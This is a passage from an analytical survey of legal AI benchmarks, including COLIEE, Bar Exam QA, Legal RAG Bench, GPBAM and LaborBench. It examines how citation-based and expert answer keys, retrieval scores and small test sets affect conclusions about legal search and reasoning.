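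Even a system that picked one correct paragraph for every conclusion would have found only 100 of the 294 correct paragraphs, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.508. The team's best official run had an F1 of 0.343. After the organizers released the key, the team changed the instruction to allow several selections and scored 0.555, above the winner's 0.490.

Alshehri and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the new instruction, but the two runs differed in other ways. The run that scored 0.343 combined three different language models, gave them no solved examples and used a tiebreaker when they disagreed. The later run took a majority vote among three configurations. At least one had solved examples, and two used the same model, DeepSeek-V3. Two runs of DeepSeek-V3 alone, both with solved examples, are a closer comparison. The model scored 0.338 when limited to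 one paragraph and 0.549 when allowed several. This gain is almost the same as the original one, so the instruction probably did cause most of the improvement. The comparison with the winner is less fair, because the winning team had to submit its results without knowing that the number of correct paragraphs had changed.

The same figures contradict another of the paper's explanations. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek-V3 run's entire fall, from 0.764 on the development data to 0.338, to the larger number of correct paragraphs, but allowing several selections recovered only about half of the loss. The other half must have a different cause, such as harder cases or labels that follow a different standard.

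Other teams may have made the same assumption. All three NOWJ runs had precision above 0.70 and recall below 0.33, which is consistent with selecting too few paragraphs. Ngo and colleagues blame overly strict language models, and suspect that the first search step also discarded some correct paragraphs. In 2023, when the test had an average of 1.2 correct paragraphs, the best F1 was 0.746. The lower 2026 result of 0.490 does not show that systems had become worse at legal entailment.

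### What citations leave out

A citation is good evidence that a judge found a case useful. But judges cite a few suitable authorities and then stop, as the Court of Justice did in the EU data, so a missing citation is much weaker evidence that a case is irrelevant. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026), a British benchmark built from citations, acknowledges that uncited paragraphs may be relevant.

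Judges also use search engines. If a judge searches a database and cites one of the first results, the answer key partly reflects what that search engine ranked highly. Scoring against the key then favors new systems that resemble the old engine and penalizes those that find better but previously overlooked cases. Rampisela and colleagues list this feedback loop as a limitation of their own dataset. They have some evidence that simple text matching did not determine the citations. For 67% of the 69 queries they checked, some paragraph outside the key matched the query's wording more closely than any paragraph in the key. Other kinds of search could still create the loop, and nobody has recorded which results the judges saw.

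Judges also cite cases for points that have nothing to do with the facts. *Legal RAG Bench* gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. Courts around the world still cite the case, often in disputes with very different facts. The example supports the paper's criticism of the Indian Supreme Court datasets, known as AILA. A system that sees only the facts of a dispute may be unable to tell which point of law the lawyers wanted to support. The critics work for Isaacus, which sells a legal search model and publishes a rival benchmark, but their argument does not depend on its products.

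The criticism applies less strongly to COLIEE. A Task 1 query includes the judge's reasoning, so a passage on the duty of care may remain after the name *Donoghue* is removed. But the label covers the whole cited case, so a system can get credit for matching two judgments because both concern refugees from the same country, even if the judge cited the earlier one for a rule about late filings.

### The case for citations, and some repairs

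The main argument for using citations is that people don't have to label the data by hand. The law students and the paralegal who worked on *CanLegalRAGBench* needed two to three hours to answer a batch of eight queries, and the benchmark has 532 queries. LePaRD, a dataset built automatically from quotations in US judgments, has 4.3 million examples. At two hours per batch of eight, people would need more than a million hours to label that many. Learning systems need large numbers of examples, and COLIEE could hardly have offered 2,001 labeled judgments for training in 2026 if experts had needed to find the precedents for each one.

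A judge who cites a case as authority also has much more at stake than an annotator, because the citation appears in a public document that lawyers may attack on appeal. Rampisela and colleagues describe citations as evidence of what the court itself considered relevant. Citations are the natural answer key for a tool meant to predict or suggest them.

An incomplete key may still rank systems correctly. The key for *CanLegalRAGBench* came from annotators rather than citations, but it was also incomplete. When legal experts re-examined the results of four search systems on 30 of its queries, they found many relevant cases that the key had counted as wrong. Adding these cases to the key raised scores on a measure that rewards relevant results near the top of the list, but lowered recall for most systems because there were now more cases to find. On each measure, only one pair of systems changed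 places, and their scores had been about a point apart. The test was small, but its result agrees with the TREC evidence that rankings are more stable than absolute scores.

Several newer benchmarks are designed to fix particular defects. Premasiri and Ranasinghe searched 64,284 British judgments for citations to specific paragraphs. Each query is a paragraph with its citation masked, and the target is the paragraph it cited. The candidates include other paragraphs from the cited case, known as hard negatives because they are easy to confuse with the target. The case's citation count, filing date and general subject cannot help a system choose between two paragraphs of the same judgment. The best system ranked the cited paragraph first for 54% of the 4,403 test queries and in the top 50 for 88%.

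But hard negatives make missing labels a bigger problem. A judgment may state a rule in one paragraph and restate it two paragraphs later, and if the later judge cited only the first statement, the benchmark counts the second as wrong. The collection is also limited to 8,739 candidate paragraphs, far fewer than the judgments contain. The comparison between models is weaker than the benchmark, because the researchers trained every model with the same settings, which suited some models much better than others. After training, one model ranked the cited paragraph first 54% of the time, up from 29%, while another fell from 36% to 3%.

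Other datasets use experts' definitions of relevance instead of citations, so a case can count as relevant even if no judge ever cited it. For LeCaRDv2, a Chinese collection, specialists in criminal law judged whether cases were similar, taking into account the nature of the offense, the penalty and the procedure. LEGAR BENCH, a Korean benchmark, covers 411 types of crime and 1.2 million candidate cases. Expert definitions resolve the complaint about missing citations, but similarity of facts and charges doesn't establish which cases a court would follow. Two thefts may be nearly identical, yet a lawyer arguing about the meaning of "dishonestly" may need a fraud case from a higher court.

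### Exam questions and Civil Code articles

COLIEE defines relevance more firmly in the answer key for its statute tasks. Its 2024 rules count an article as relevant if its meaning is enough to answer the question yes or no. If the answer requires several articles together, all of them are relevant, and if either of two articles would suffice alone, both are.

One published sample concerns a buyer's claims against a seller when something is wrong with the title to the land. Article 566 covers land that someone else has a right to use, and gives the buyer one year from learning of the problem to make a claim. Article 567 covers a buyer who loses the property because a lender enforces a mortgage, and it mentions no time limit. The exam statement is that a time limit applies in the first situation but not in the second. The answer is yes, and the key includes both articles because a reader needs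 both to check the statement.

Bar examiners write questions that should have one correct answer, so few are likely to be disputed the way questions in real litigation are. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also means the tasks leave out much of what makes legal reasoning difficult.

Until 2025, Task 3 scored only the articles that a system found. Satoh (2026), in *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation*, announced that teams would now have to submit answers together with the articles. The 2026 leaderboard ranks teams by the share of correct answers, and the quality of the search has become a secondary figure:

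| Run | Correct answers (of 82) | Recall of articles | F2 for articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOWJ, run 1 | 78 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| JNLP, run 1 | 74 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| codyrag | 70 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

NOWJ's search step selected 20 articles per question. Submitting all 20 when only one is correct gives a precision of 0.05, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.21, which is close to the team's actual score. The system evidently submitted nearly everything it retrieved and relied on the language model to identify the relevant articles. JNLP's run selected articles much more precisely but got four more answers wrong. The competition ranks NOWJ higher, though a lawyer checking the reasoning might prefer JNLP's list.

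A yes/no score also has a high baseline. The 2026 key had 41 statements for each answer, so guessing would be right about half the time. The Durham team told its models that the two answers were about equally common, which is useful for taking the test but unrelated to the Civil Code.

Task 4 gives systems the same 82 statements together with the correct articles. This is an oracle condition, which separates failures of reasoning from failures of search by supplying the right sources. The organizers released the articles only after the Task 3 deadline because they would have given away the answers to that task. The Durham team ran a majority vote among nine language model configurations on both tasks. It got 77 statements right with the official articles and 71 with the articles the team's own search had found. Alshehri and colleagues report a gap of 9.7 percentage points rather than 7.3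 because they compare the second score with that of a stronger ensemble, which had won Task 4.

The search found all the correct articles for 78 of the 82 questions, so missing articles can explain at most four of the six lost answers. The team suspects that irrelevant articles confused the weaker models. Qwen3-235B, a strong model, got 75 right on its own with the same search results. Tests with US bar exam questions measure in more detail whether finding the law leads to a correct answer.

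### How much 82 questions can show

On a test of 82 questions, each question is worth 1.2 percentage points. The Durham team's 79 correct answers come to 96.3%, but a slightly different set of questions could have produced a different figure. The Wilson method gives a range of plausible values for the system's long-run accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers (79/82), n is the number of questions (82), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 90% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula is a poor choice for scores this high because it would give an upper limit above 100%.

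Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent. The labels of the 2023 questions show that several statements often came from the same exam question, so a system that misunderstands the topic may get more than one wrong.

All the teams answered the same questions, so two systems can be compared only on the questions where one was right and the other wrong. The most favorable case for the leader is that it gets every question right that its rival does, plus k more. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided split in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 6.3% for five questions and 3.1% for six. Even in this case, a lead has to be at least six questions to be significant at the usual 5% level. The best runs of the top six teams in Task 4 had between 74 and 79 correct answers, a gap of five, so these scores are not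 good statistical grounds for ranking the first of these teams above the sixth.

Results in other years also varied with the exam used. The Durham team chose nine models by searching for the combination that did best on past exams. The models' combined vote scored 87.3% on questions from the 2019 exam and 96.3% on those from 2020. In 2023, Goebel and colleagues compared systems across three exams and found that the ranking changed. The official winner scored 78% on the newest questions but only 65% on those from 2019, where another team's system led with 71%.

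The most extreme case is a NOWJ run in which a language model had to reason through a strict series of steps. It scored 90% on the 2020 questions but exactly 50% in the 2026 competition, the same score a program would have got by always answering "incorrect". Ngo and colleagues think the strict instructions made the model fall back on that answer.

High scores in Task 4 show that systems can usually apply a short, given text to a short statement. The winning system's three errors look like errors of legal reading. In two, most of the models took an exception beginning with "provided that" for a denial of the main rule, and in the third they all confused "all" with "any". But a correct yes or no doesn't show how the model reached it. The Durham team examined 4,825 written explanations from five models, of which 813 ended in a wrong answer. In 19% of DeepSeek-R1's explanations that ended in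 a wrong answer, the model brought in Civil Code articles that were not in the text it was supposed to apply. In 2023 the organizers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes gave the right yes or no with irrelevant or mistaken reasons.

### Keeping the exam out of the training data

Exam questions and their answers become public, so a model may have been trained on them. Goebel and colleagues raised this concern about contamination in 2023, when nobody outside the companies knew what data the newest models were trained on. For Tasks 3 and 4, COLIEE now allows only models with downloadable weights that were released before a fixed date, which was July 15, 2025 for the 2026 competition. The test questions come from a recent bar exam. A model released before those questions became public cannot have memorized them, and other researchers can repeat the test on the same model because its weights are available.

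The rule protects the new questions but not the old ones, which teams use to tune their systems. If memory of past exams had greatly inflated the tuning results, scores should have dropped on the new exam. Instead, the Durham system rose from 93.0% on past exams to 96.3% on the new one, and NOWJ's simplest system scored 87.8%, within the range of its earlier results. NOWJ's step-by-step run did score far lower, but the team's explanation accounts for the drop at least as well as memorization would.

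The restriction also means that the leaderboard does not show what the best available AI can do. In 2023, the organizers excluded several runs from the official results because the runs relied on services whose models outsiders could not inspect or preserve. The best excluded run answered 82 of 101 questions correctly, compared with 79 for the official winner. By the June 2026 workshop, every model permitted in the statute tasks was at least ten months old.

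The case law tasks have a different weakness. Canadian judgments are public, so a language model may have been trained on the full text of a query judgment, including its citations. The model could then recall those citations even though the competition's copy omits them. A cutoff date would help only if the test used judgments published after it.

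## Bar Exam QA, Legal RAG Bench and GPBAM: whether finding the law produces the right answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system passes documents to a language model, which then writes the answer. Many legal AI products work this way, and their developers expect better search to produce better answers. In a small test of that idea at COLIEE, the Durham team did better with the official articles than with its own search results. Three larger experiments score search and answers on the same questions. Their results differ on how much search matters, and the reasons show when a retrieval score is a useful indicator of answer quality.

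### From the facts to the rule to the passage

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, introduced two datasets. Bar Exam QA has 3,010 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US bar exam and a collection of about 857,000 passages, mostly paragraphs from court decisions. Each question has a gold passage, which is the one that counts as correct. For the 1,195 questions from past exams, a law student found the gold passages by following the steps of legal research:

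1. The student used study guides and other secondary sources to identify the rule that the question tested.
2. The student wrote a search for Westlaw, a commercial database of cases. One such search looked for decisions with "due process" and "termination" in the same paragraph. The student then read the case summaries to find a decision that stated the rule.
3. The student copied a short, general statement of the rule from that decision.

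The main difference from real research is that the student already knew the correct answer. The other 1,815 questions come from a commercial practice book, and their gold passages are the explanations in its answer key.

One question concerns a private school that gets free textbooks, a tax exemption and 20% of its budget from the state. In a lecture, a history teacher criticizes the school's uniforms and encourages students to protest. The headmaster fires him on the spot, with almost two years left on his contract, and the school refuses him a hearing. Will he win a federal lawsuit claiming that the school violated his constitutional rights?

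A lawyer first has to ask whether the firing counts as an act of the state, because the constitutional rights the facts suggest, free speech and the right to a hearing, restrict only the government. Private conduct counts as an act of the state only if the private party performs an exclusively public function or the state is significantly involved in the act. Education has never been an exclusively public function, and state money and a license do not involve the state in the school's staffing decisions, so the teacher loses.

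The gold passage begins with the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and states this rule. The question mentions neither the clause nor the amendment, and many of its words are about uniforms, contracts and the headmaster. Someone who searched for those words would find disputes about school uniforms. A searcher must recognize the legal issue before finding the passage, which is a step of legal reasoning.

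Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes/no questions about landlord and tenant law, with about 1.8 million passages from state statutes. The answers come from a public database on evictions, for which legally trained researchers looked them up and cited the statutes. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the dataset repeats 226 questions across 48 jurisdictions, and the answers to 183 of them vary by jurisdiction. General knowledge of housing law is therefore not enough. Each search covers a single jurisdiction, with between 10,676 and 155,974 passages, so it is easier than the size of the full collection suggests.

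### How often search found the passage

Zheng and colleagues measured the word overlap between each question and its gold passage on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to rare words. The overlap averaged 0.07 for Bar Exam QA and 0.09 for Housing Statute QA, compared with 0.27 for COLIEE's case-law task. They then tested BM25, a standard word-matching method, and E5, a family of neural search models. They also tried adding text to each query. GPT-3.5, an older language model, generated this text from the question, identifying the legal issue and stating a rule that might apply.

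The table shows how often the first ten results included the gold passage. Housing questions can have several gold passages, and retrieving any one of them counted as a success.

| Search method | Past bar exams | Practice bar exams | Housing statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 40.8% |
| BM25 with GPT-3.5's rule | 3.1% | 16.3% | 51.1% |
| E5-large | 0.9% | 10.0% | 50.6% |
| E5-large with GPT-3.5's rule | 5.2% | 19.8% | 52.7% |
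| E5-mistral | 3.3% | 11.9% | 65.3% |
| E5-mistral with GPT-3.5's rule | 7.0% | 11.0% | 68.8% |

The paper also gives E5-mistral an overall score of 15.3% on the bar exam questions. This is higher than its score on either part, which is impossible for an average, so the figure must be a mistake or come from a different setup.

The added rule helped in most cases, while asking GPT-3.5 only to paraphrase the bar exam questions did not. This supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that the search itself requires reasoning. However, the added text does not have to state the law correctly to help the search. For a question about a newspaper that printed true details of a woman's birth, GPT-3.5 suggested that truth could be a defense, which the gold passage contradicts, but it correctly named the claim as "public disclosure of private facts", the right phrase to search for.

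Retrieval on past exams was probably better than the very low scores suggest, because courts restate common rules many times and each of these questions has only one gold passage. Passages for the practice exams were easier to find, probably because an answer-key explanation discusses the facts of its own question.

### What the right passage was worth

Zheng and colleagues also ran an oracle condition, in which they gave the language model the gold passage directly. In another comparison, they gave it GPT-3.5's statement of the rule, with no search. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would score higher.

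| Test and model | No passage | GPT-3.5's rule | Retrieved passage | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam, GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Bar exam, Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | not tested | not tested | 68.8% |
| Housing, Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 70.2% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| Housing, GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

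The oracle condition splits the distance from a perfect score into two parts:

100 − accuracy with search = (oracle accuracy − accuracy with search) + (100 − oracle accuracy)

For GPT-4o-mini on the bar exam, the gap is 49.8 points. Perfect search would close 12.5 points of it and leave 37.2. On the housing questions, perfect search would close 6.3 points and leave 22.0.

The second part is a rough measure of failure to use the law, because it also includes any errors in the answer key and any questions that need more than one passage. On the bar exam, some gold passages make the task easier than applying a rule. For example, the passage about the fired teacher also explains why this particular school is not acting for the state. If a model receives such an explanation and still picks the wrong answer, its failure is closer to a reading error than a research error.

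On the housing questions, search appears to have raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 23.5 points. But text written by GPT-3.5 raised it by 20.3 points with no statute retrieved, and Llama 3 8B did slightly better with that text than with the retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini scored close to chance without a passage, so perhaps almost any relevant text would have moved it away from a bad default. If the experiment had compared only search with no search, readers would have credited the statutes with most of that gain.

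Zheng and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why better retrieval often had little effect on answers. If a model gains 20 points from the gold passage, finding that passage for another 10% of questions should add only 2 points:

gain in accuracy = gain in recall × (accuracy with gold passage − accuracy without)

The calculation assumes that every other passage is useless, which the paper's own data contradict. On the housing questions, BM25's first result was a gold passage 14.7% of the time, so Llama 3 8B should have gained about 2.4 points, but it gained 9.4. Either unlabeled statutes also contained the answer or, as with GPT-3.5's text, the model benefited from material that was merely on the right subject. In both cases, recall poorly predicted the size of the gain.

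### Six combinations of search and language model

*Legal RAG Bench* measures the effect of search by changing one component at a time. Its collection has 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a criminal law manual published by the Judicial College of Victoria, Australia. The researchers picked passages at random and wrote 100 questions about them by hand. As far as possible, each question required only its own passage to answer and was worded differently from it.

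Legal RAG Bench combined three search models with two language models and ran all 100 questions through each of the six combinations. If accuracy changes when only one of the two models is swapped, the difference must come from that model. The design can also reveal interactions, such as one language model losing more accuracy than the other when search results are poor.

GPT-5.2, one of the two language models tested, also served as the judge. It decided whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. A third check recorded whether the search had found the labeled passage. Together these determined the type of error:

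| Retrieved passages support the answer? | Answer correct? | Labeled passage found? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Hallucination |
| Yes | No | No | Retrieval error |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning error |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | No error |

The order of the checks affects the number of hallucinations recorded. If the search misses the passage and the language model invents an answer, the error counts as a hallucination, even though better search might have prevented it. The crossed design can detect this indirectly, by showing whether a better search model reduces hallucinations.

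| Search model | Labeled passage found | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Accuracy varied by as much as 20 points between search models but by only 1 to 2 points between language models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The search model also affected hallucination. With the two weaker search models, the retrieved passages supported GPT-5.2's answers 9 or 10 points less often than Gemini's, but with Kanon 2 there was no detectable difference. The paper concludes that retrieval limits how well many modern legal RAG systems can perform.

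The authors founded Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code. Kanon 2 did not lead in an outside test, *CanLegalRAGBench*. Its best setup found 40.6% of the relevant Canadian cases in the first ten results, compared with 45.6% for a newer Google model and 43.1% for Google's open Gemma model. Kanon 2's advantage may therefore depend on the collection or the kind of question. The finding that search mattered on the Victorian questions doesn't depend on who built the best model.

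The choice of components limits the conclusion more seriously. The search models differed by 34 points in how often they found the passage, whereas the two language models were leading systems of similar ability. The choice of language model would have mattered more if the researchers had included a much weaker one.

The experiment also included no test without passages and no oracle condition, in which the models are always given the labeled passage, so it cannot show how much the models already knew. The models evidently did not always need the labeled passage. With OpenAI's search model, Gemini answered 77 questions correctly although the search had found the labeled passage for only 52, so at least 25 correct answers must have come from other passages or from memory. Some of the error labels are therefore doubtful, because a wrong answer counts as a retrieval error when the system misses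 the labeled passage, even if it found another that states the rule.

### German exam essays

*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) contains 81 German public law cases from an exam preparation course at the University of Passau. For each case, a model receives facts averaging 924 words and must write a complete legal opinion that identifies every issue, states the requirements of each rule, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 different provisions, while the facts mention about four.

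Three language models graded each essay against the reference solution, and the median grade became the essay's score. Without retrieval, 32 models scored between 4.81 and 76.42 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 came first, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.10 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 43.77.

The provisions cited in a reference solution also serve as the answer key for retrieval, so the same case tests both search and writing. Al Zubaer and colleagues built a collection of 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions and tested eight retrieval methods on it with seven of the models. These methods found between 3.5% and 23.9% of the cited provisions. The figures are low partly because the solutions cite so many provisions that ten retrieved passages can cover at most about 19% of them, though some methods retrieved 50 passages. In the oracle condition, models received the text of the 91.3% of cited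 provisions that were in the collection.

| Model | No statutes | Search with highest recall | Best of eight searches | Cited statutes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.9 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 30.6 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
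| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

No search method improved any model's score by more than 4.1 points, and three models did not improve significantly with any method. The scores in the "best of eight" column also tend to be somewhat too high, because each is the highest of eight noisy scores. Higher recall did not reliably lead to better essays. The method that found the most provisions gave DeepSeek its best score and Gemma its worst, which was lower than Gemma's score with no statutes.

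In the oracle condition, where the models were given the provisions, all seven scored 2 to 6 points higher, and the gain was statistically significant for six. Most of the gap to a perfect score remained, and DeepSeek, for instance, was still 52 points short. Even with the provisions supplied, no model cited more than 41.4% of those in the reference solution.

Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is applying the law rather than obtaining statutes. But the oracle supplied only statutes, and German public law also depends on doctrines developed by the courts. They found that doctrinal terms such as *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, a duty of consideration that comes up in planning disputes, appeared in 0.39% of the statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. Some of the points still lost may therefore reflect missing law. Supplying short summaries of court decisions did not help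 significantly, although the search for those summaries was also far from perfect.

The prompt also changed when the models received statutes, which could have affected the scores. To check this, the researchers gave three models the names of the cited provisions without their text. Scores changed by less than a point, so those models' oracle gain came from the text of the statutes, not from the new prompt or the list of provisions.

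No human examiner graded the essays, so the size of the gains depends on judges that may share a bias. The seven models also do not include the two that scored highest without retrieval. Nobody yet knows whether Claude Opus 5, which writes much better opinions, would make better use of the statutes.

### Why search mattered more in some experiments

Search helped little on both Bar Exam QA and GPBAM, but for different reasons. On the bar exam, search usually failed to find the gold passage, and giving GPT-4o-mini that passage directly added 13 points. On GPBAM's German essays, supplying nearly all the cited provisions added an average of 4 points across the seven models. Better search would therefore have helped more on the bar exam than on GPBAM.

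The amount of law that an answer needs explains part of the gap. Each Victorian question depends on a single passage, so finding it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A typical German case covers eight topics under a dozen statutes. A model that finds one more relevant provision may improve one paragraph of a long opinion, and it still has to connect that provision with the others.

*CanLegalRAGBench* falls between these extremes. Its systems wrote free-form answers to specific legal questions, which were scored for accuracy by the share of claims in each answer that an expert's answer supported. Accuracy was 42% to 49% with search and 58% to 63% when the systems could retrieve only from the cases the expert had used. This gain of about 15 points may overstate the legal improvement, because a system that reads the expert's sources will make more of the same claims. The measure also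 penalizes correct claims that the expert left out.

Search helps less when a model already knows the law. The past bar exam questions are in a public dataset that developers may have used for training, and bar exams test settled rules that appear in many textbooks. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison with a system that searches the web. GPT-4o-mini answered 55.2% of 594 past questions correctly without search, and 55.9% or 54.4% with it, depending on the search engine. On a sample of 100 questions, the newer GPT-5.4-mini scored 74% without search and between 69% and 76% with different versions of it, but these differences were within the margin of error.

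Another 50 questions, written for the same study, depend on legal changes between 2024 and 2026. On these, GPT-5.4-mini scored 84% without search and 90% to 92% with it. Search would be expected to help with recent law, but the difference is only three or four questions.

The models' scores on the German essays are harder to explain by missing knowledge alone. In a separate task, Al Zubaer and colleagues asked all 32 models to recite from memory 100 provisions that are common in the reference solutions. Models that recited more accurately also wrote better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But supplying the statute text did not close much of the gap between models, as it should have if the text itself caused the better essays. This may be because a model trained on enough German law to recite its statutes was also trained on the judgments and commentaries that show how to apply them,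 and a retrieved provision doesn't include that background.

Grading also affects the results. *Legal RAG Bench* criticizes Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA because closed questions cannot show when a correct answer is unsupported. Yuan and Wang's results support this criticism. On the 100 bar exam questions, a system that kept searching until it judged its evidence sufficient was about as accurate as one that searched once. But its cited sources supported 147 of its 621 claims, compared with 64 of 589 for the single-search system. A language model made those judgments, and its agreement with a human checker was modest, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact counts. Better-supported claims help a lawyer who has to verify an answer, but the accuracy score does not measure this benefit of further searching.

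### What a retrieval score predicts about reasoning

A retrieval score is most likely to predict correct answers when a question depends on one findable text that the model does not know but can apply once it has it. The Victorian questions seem to meet these conditions. Even there, finding the labeled passage for 34 more questions in every 100 produced about 17 more correct answers, and nobody could have worked out that ratio from the retrieval scores. To learn what search contributes, a benchmark builder needs at least two more measurements on the same questions, one without sources and one with the correct sources supplied.

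Better retrieval can accompany worse answers. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the Qwen system ranked relevant cases higher when a query used a lawyer's language instead of a layperson's. Its ranking score rose from 0.442 to 0.508, while its answer accuracy fell from 43.5% to 41.4%. The drop is small and may be noise, but accuracy showed no sign of the improvement expected from better retrieval.

A high retrieval score also doesn't establish that a system reasoned during the search. On Bar Exam QA, a system may find a passage because it recognized the legal issue, which is part of a lawyer's reasoning, or because it saw similar questions in training and remembered which rule goes with them. In one of GPBAM's retrieval methods, a language model named provisions from memory and a program looked them up. With ten passages, this method found 9.0% of the cited provisions, while a combination of word matching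 and neural search found 3.5%. A retrieval leaderboard would rank the first method higher without showing that its lead came from memory.

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that knowing where the law is and using it well are related but separate abilities in Chinese law. It asked ten models to locate statutory text from memory and to analyze 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts. The two scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.70, depending on how precise the location had to be. Doubao-1.5-Pro named the right article most often, 58.8% of the time, but ranked seventh in case analysis.

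## LaborBench: an expert answer key with errors

The answer key for LaborBench comes from lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance, which temporarily pays people who lose their jobs. The rules vary by state within limits set by federal law. About half a dozen of the Department's lawyers spend roughly six months a year comparing these rules, and they publish the results in about 200 pages of tables. Few legal benchmarks have an answer key based on so much expert work. But when researchers checked one AI system's false positives against the statutes, they concluded that most were provisions the lawyers had missed.

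### From a table column to a question for every state

In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) built LaborBench from the 2023 edition of the survey, which has 86 tables. Most tables have a row for each state and a column for each subtopic. One column, for example, records whether people can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits. Hariri and Ho wrote one question for the column, inserted each state's name, and used the entry in that state's row as the answer. The dataset has about 3,700 questions, some of which have a number or a phrase as the answer.

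Other tables list only the states that have a particular rule. Hariri and Ho used 20 tables to write another 1,272 yes/no questions, typically covering every state. One of these tables lists the states that define "employer" differently from federal law, which generally covers a business once it has employed someone in 20 different weeks or paid $1,500 in wages in a quarter. For the first four states, the conversion works like this:

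| State | Entry in the lawyers' table | Does the state define "employer" differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | none | No |
| Alaska | Any time | Yes |
| Arizona | none | No |
| Arkansas | 1 employee | Yes |

A state may be missing from a table because the lawyers found no such rule in its law or because they overlooked the rule. LaborBench records "no" in both cases. The survey also gives no citations for its entries, so anyone checking an answer has to find the law again. The U.S. Department of Labor never offered the survey as an answer key. In the preface to an earlier edition, *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021), the Department states that the survey is not an official interpretation of state law and asks states to send corrections.

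Hariri and Ho also assembled StateCodes, a collection of 1.8 million sections of statutes from all 50 states and 2.2 million sections of regulations from 45, so that AI systems could search the law behind the tables. They tested five language models, the newest from late 2024. Average accuracy on the yes/no questions was 54% without search and 66% with it. In a hand check of 30 outputs, the right section was among the first five search results 93% of the time. But even when a model cited the right section, its answer was correct only 79% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, since nobody had yet checked the answer key for errors.

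### Three tools on 1,647 questions

In 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* reported a test of three newer tools on 1,647 yes/no questions. Two were the survey features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, which their vendors advertise as a quick way to compare the law of all 50 states. The third was the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, built by researchers at Stanford, where LaborBench also comes from. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how STARA works:

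1. A program splits a legal code into short provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and opening words that each one depends on.
2. A keyword filter removes provisions that look irrelevant.
3. A language model reads every remaining provision, decides whether it meets the user's criteria and gives its reasons.

Ordinary search returns a few of the best matches, but STARA returns every provision that the language model accepts. This suits surveys, which aim to find everything. In an earlier test, STARA found 99.8% of the 1,469 provisions on the most complete existing list of federal crimes, plus 514 that the list omitted.

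In the LaborBench results, each "yes" counts as a returned item for precision and recall.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Earlier models with ordinary search | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

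A program that always answers "yes" is right half the time, yet its F1 is higher than either commercial tool's. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so answering "yes" too often barely lowers it. Accuracy can hide the opposite error. Lexis was six points more accurate than Westlaw even though it missed 71% of the provisions in the key, because it was usually right about states that had no such provision. Readers need both measures to see that Westlaw answered "yes" too often and Lexis not often enough.

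However, the published baseline, a program that always answers "yes", doesn't fit the original key. Its accuracy equals the share of questions whose answer is "yes", which STARA's results imply was about 41%. Its F1 would then be 0.58, lower than Westlaw's 0.64. The published figures are closer to what the researchers' corrected key would give. The paper's introduction gives a third value for the baseline F1, 0.73. Under the original key, a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 59% of the time, slightly more often than Westlaw.

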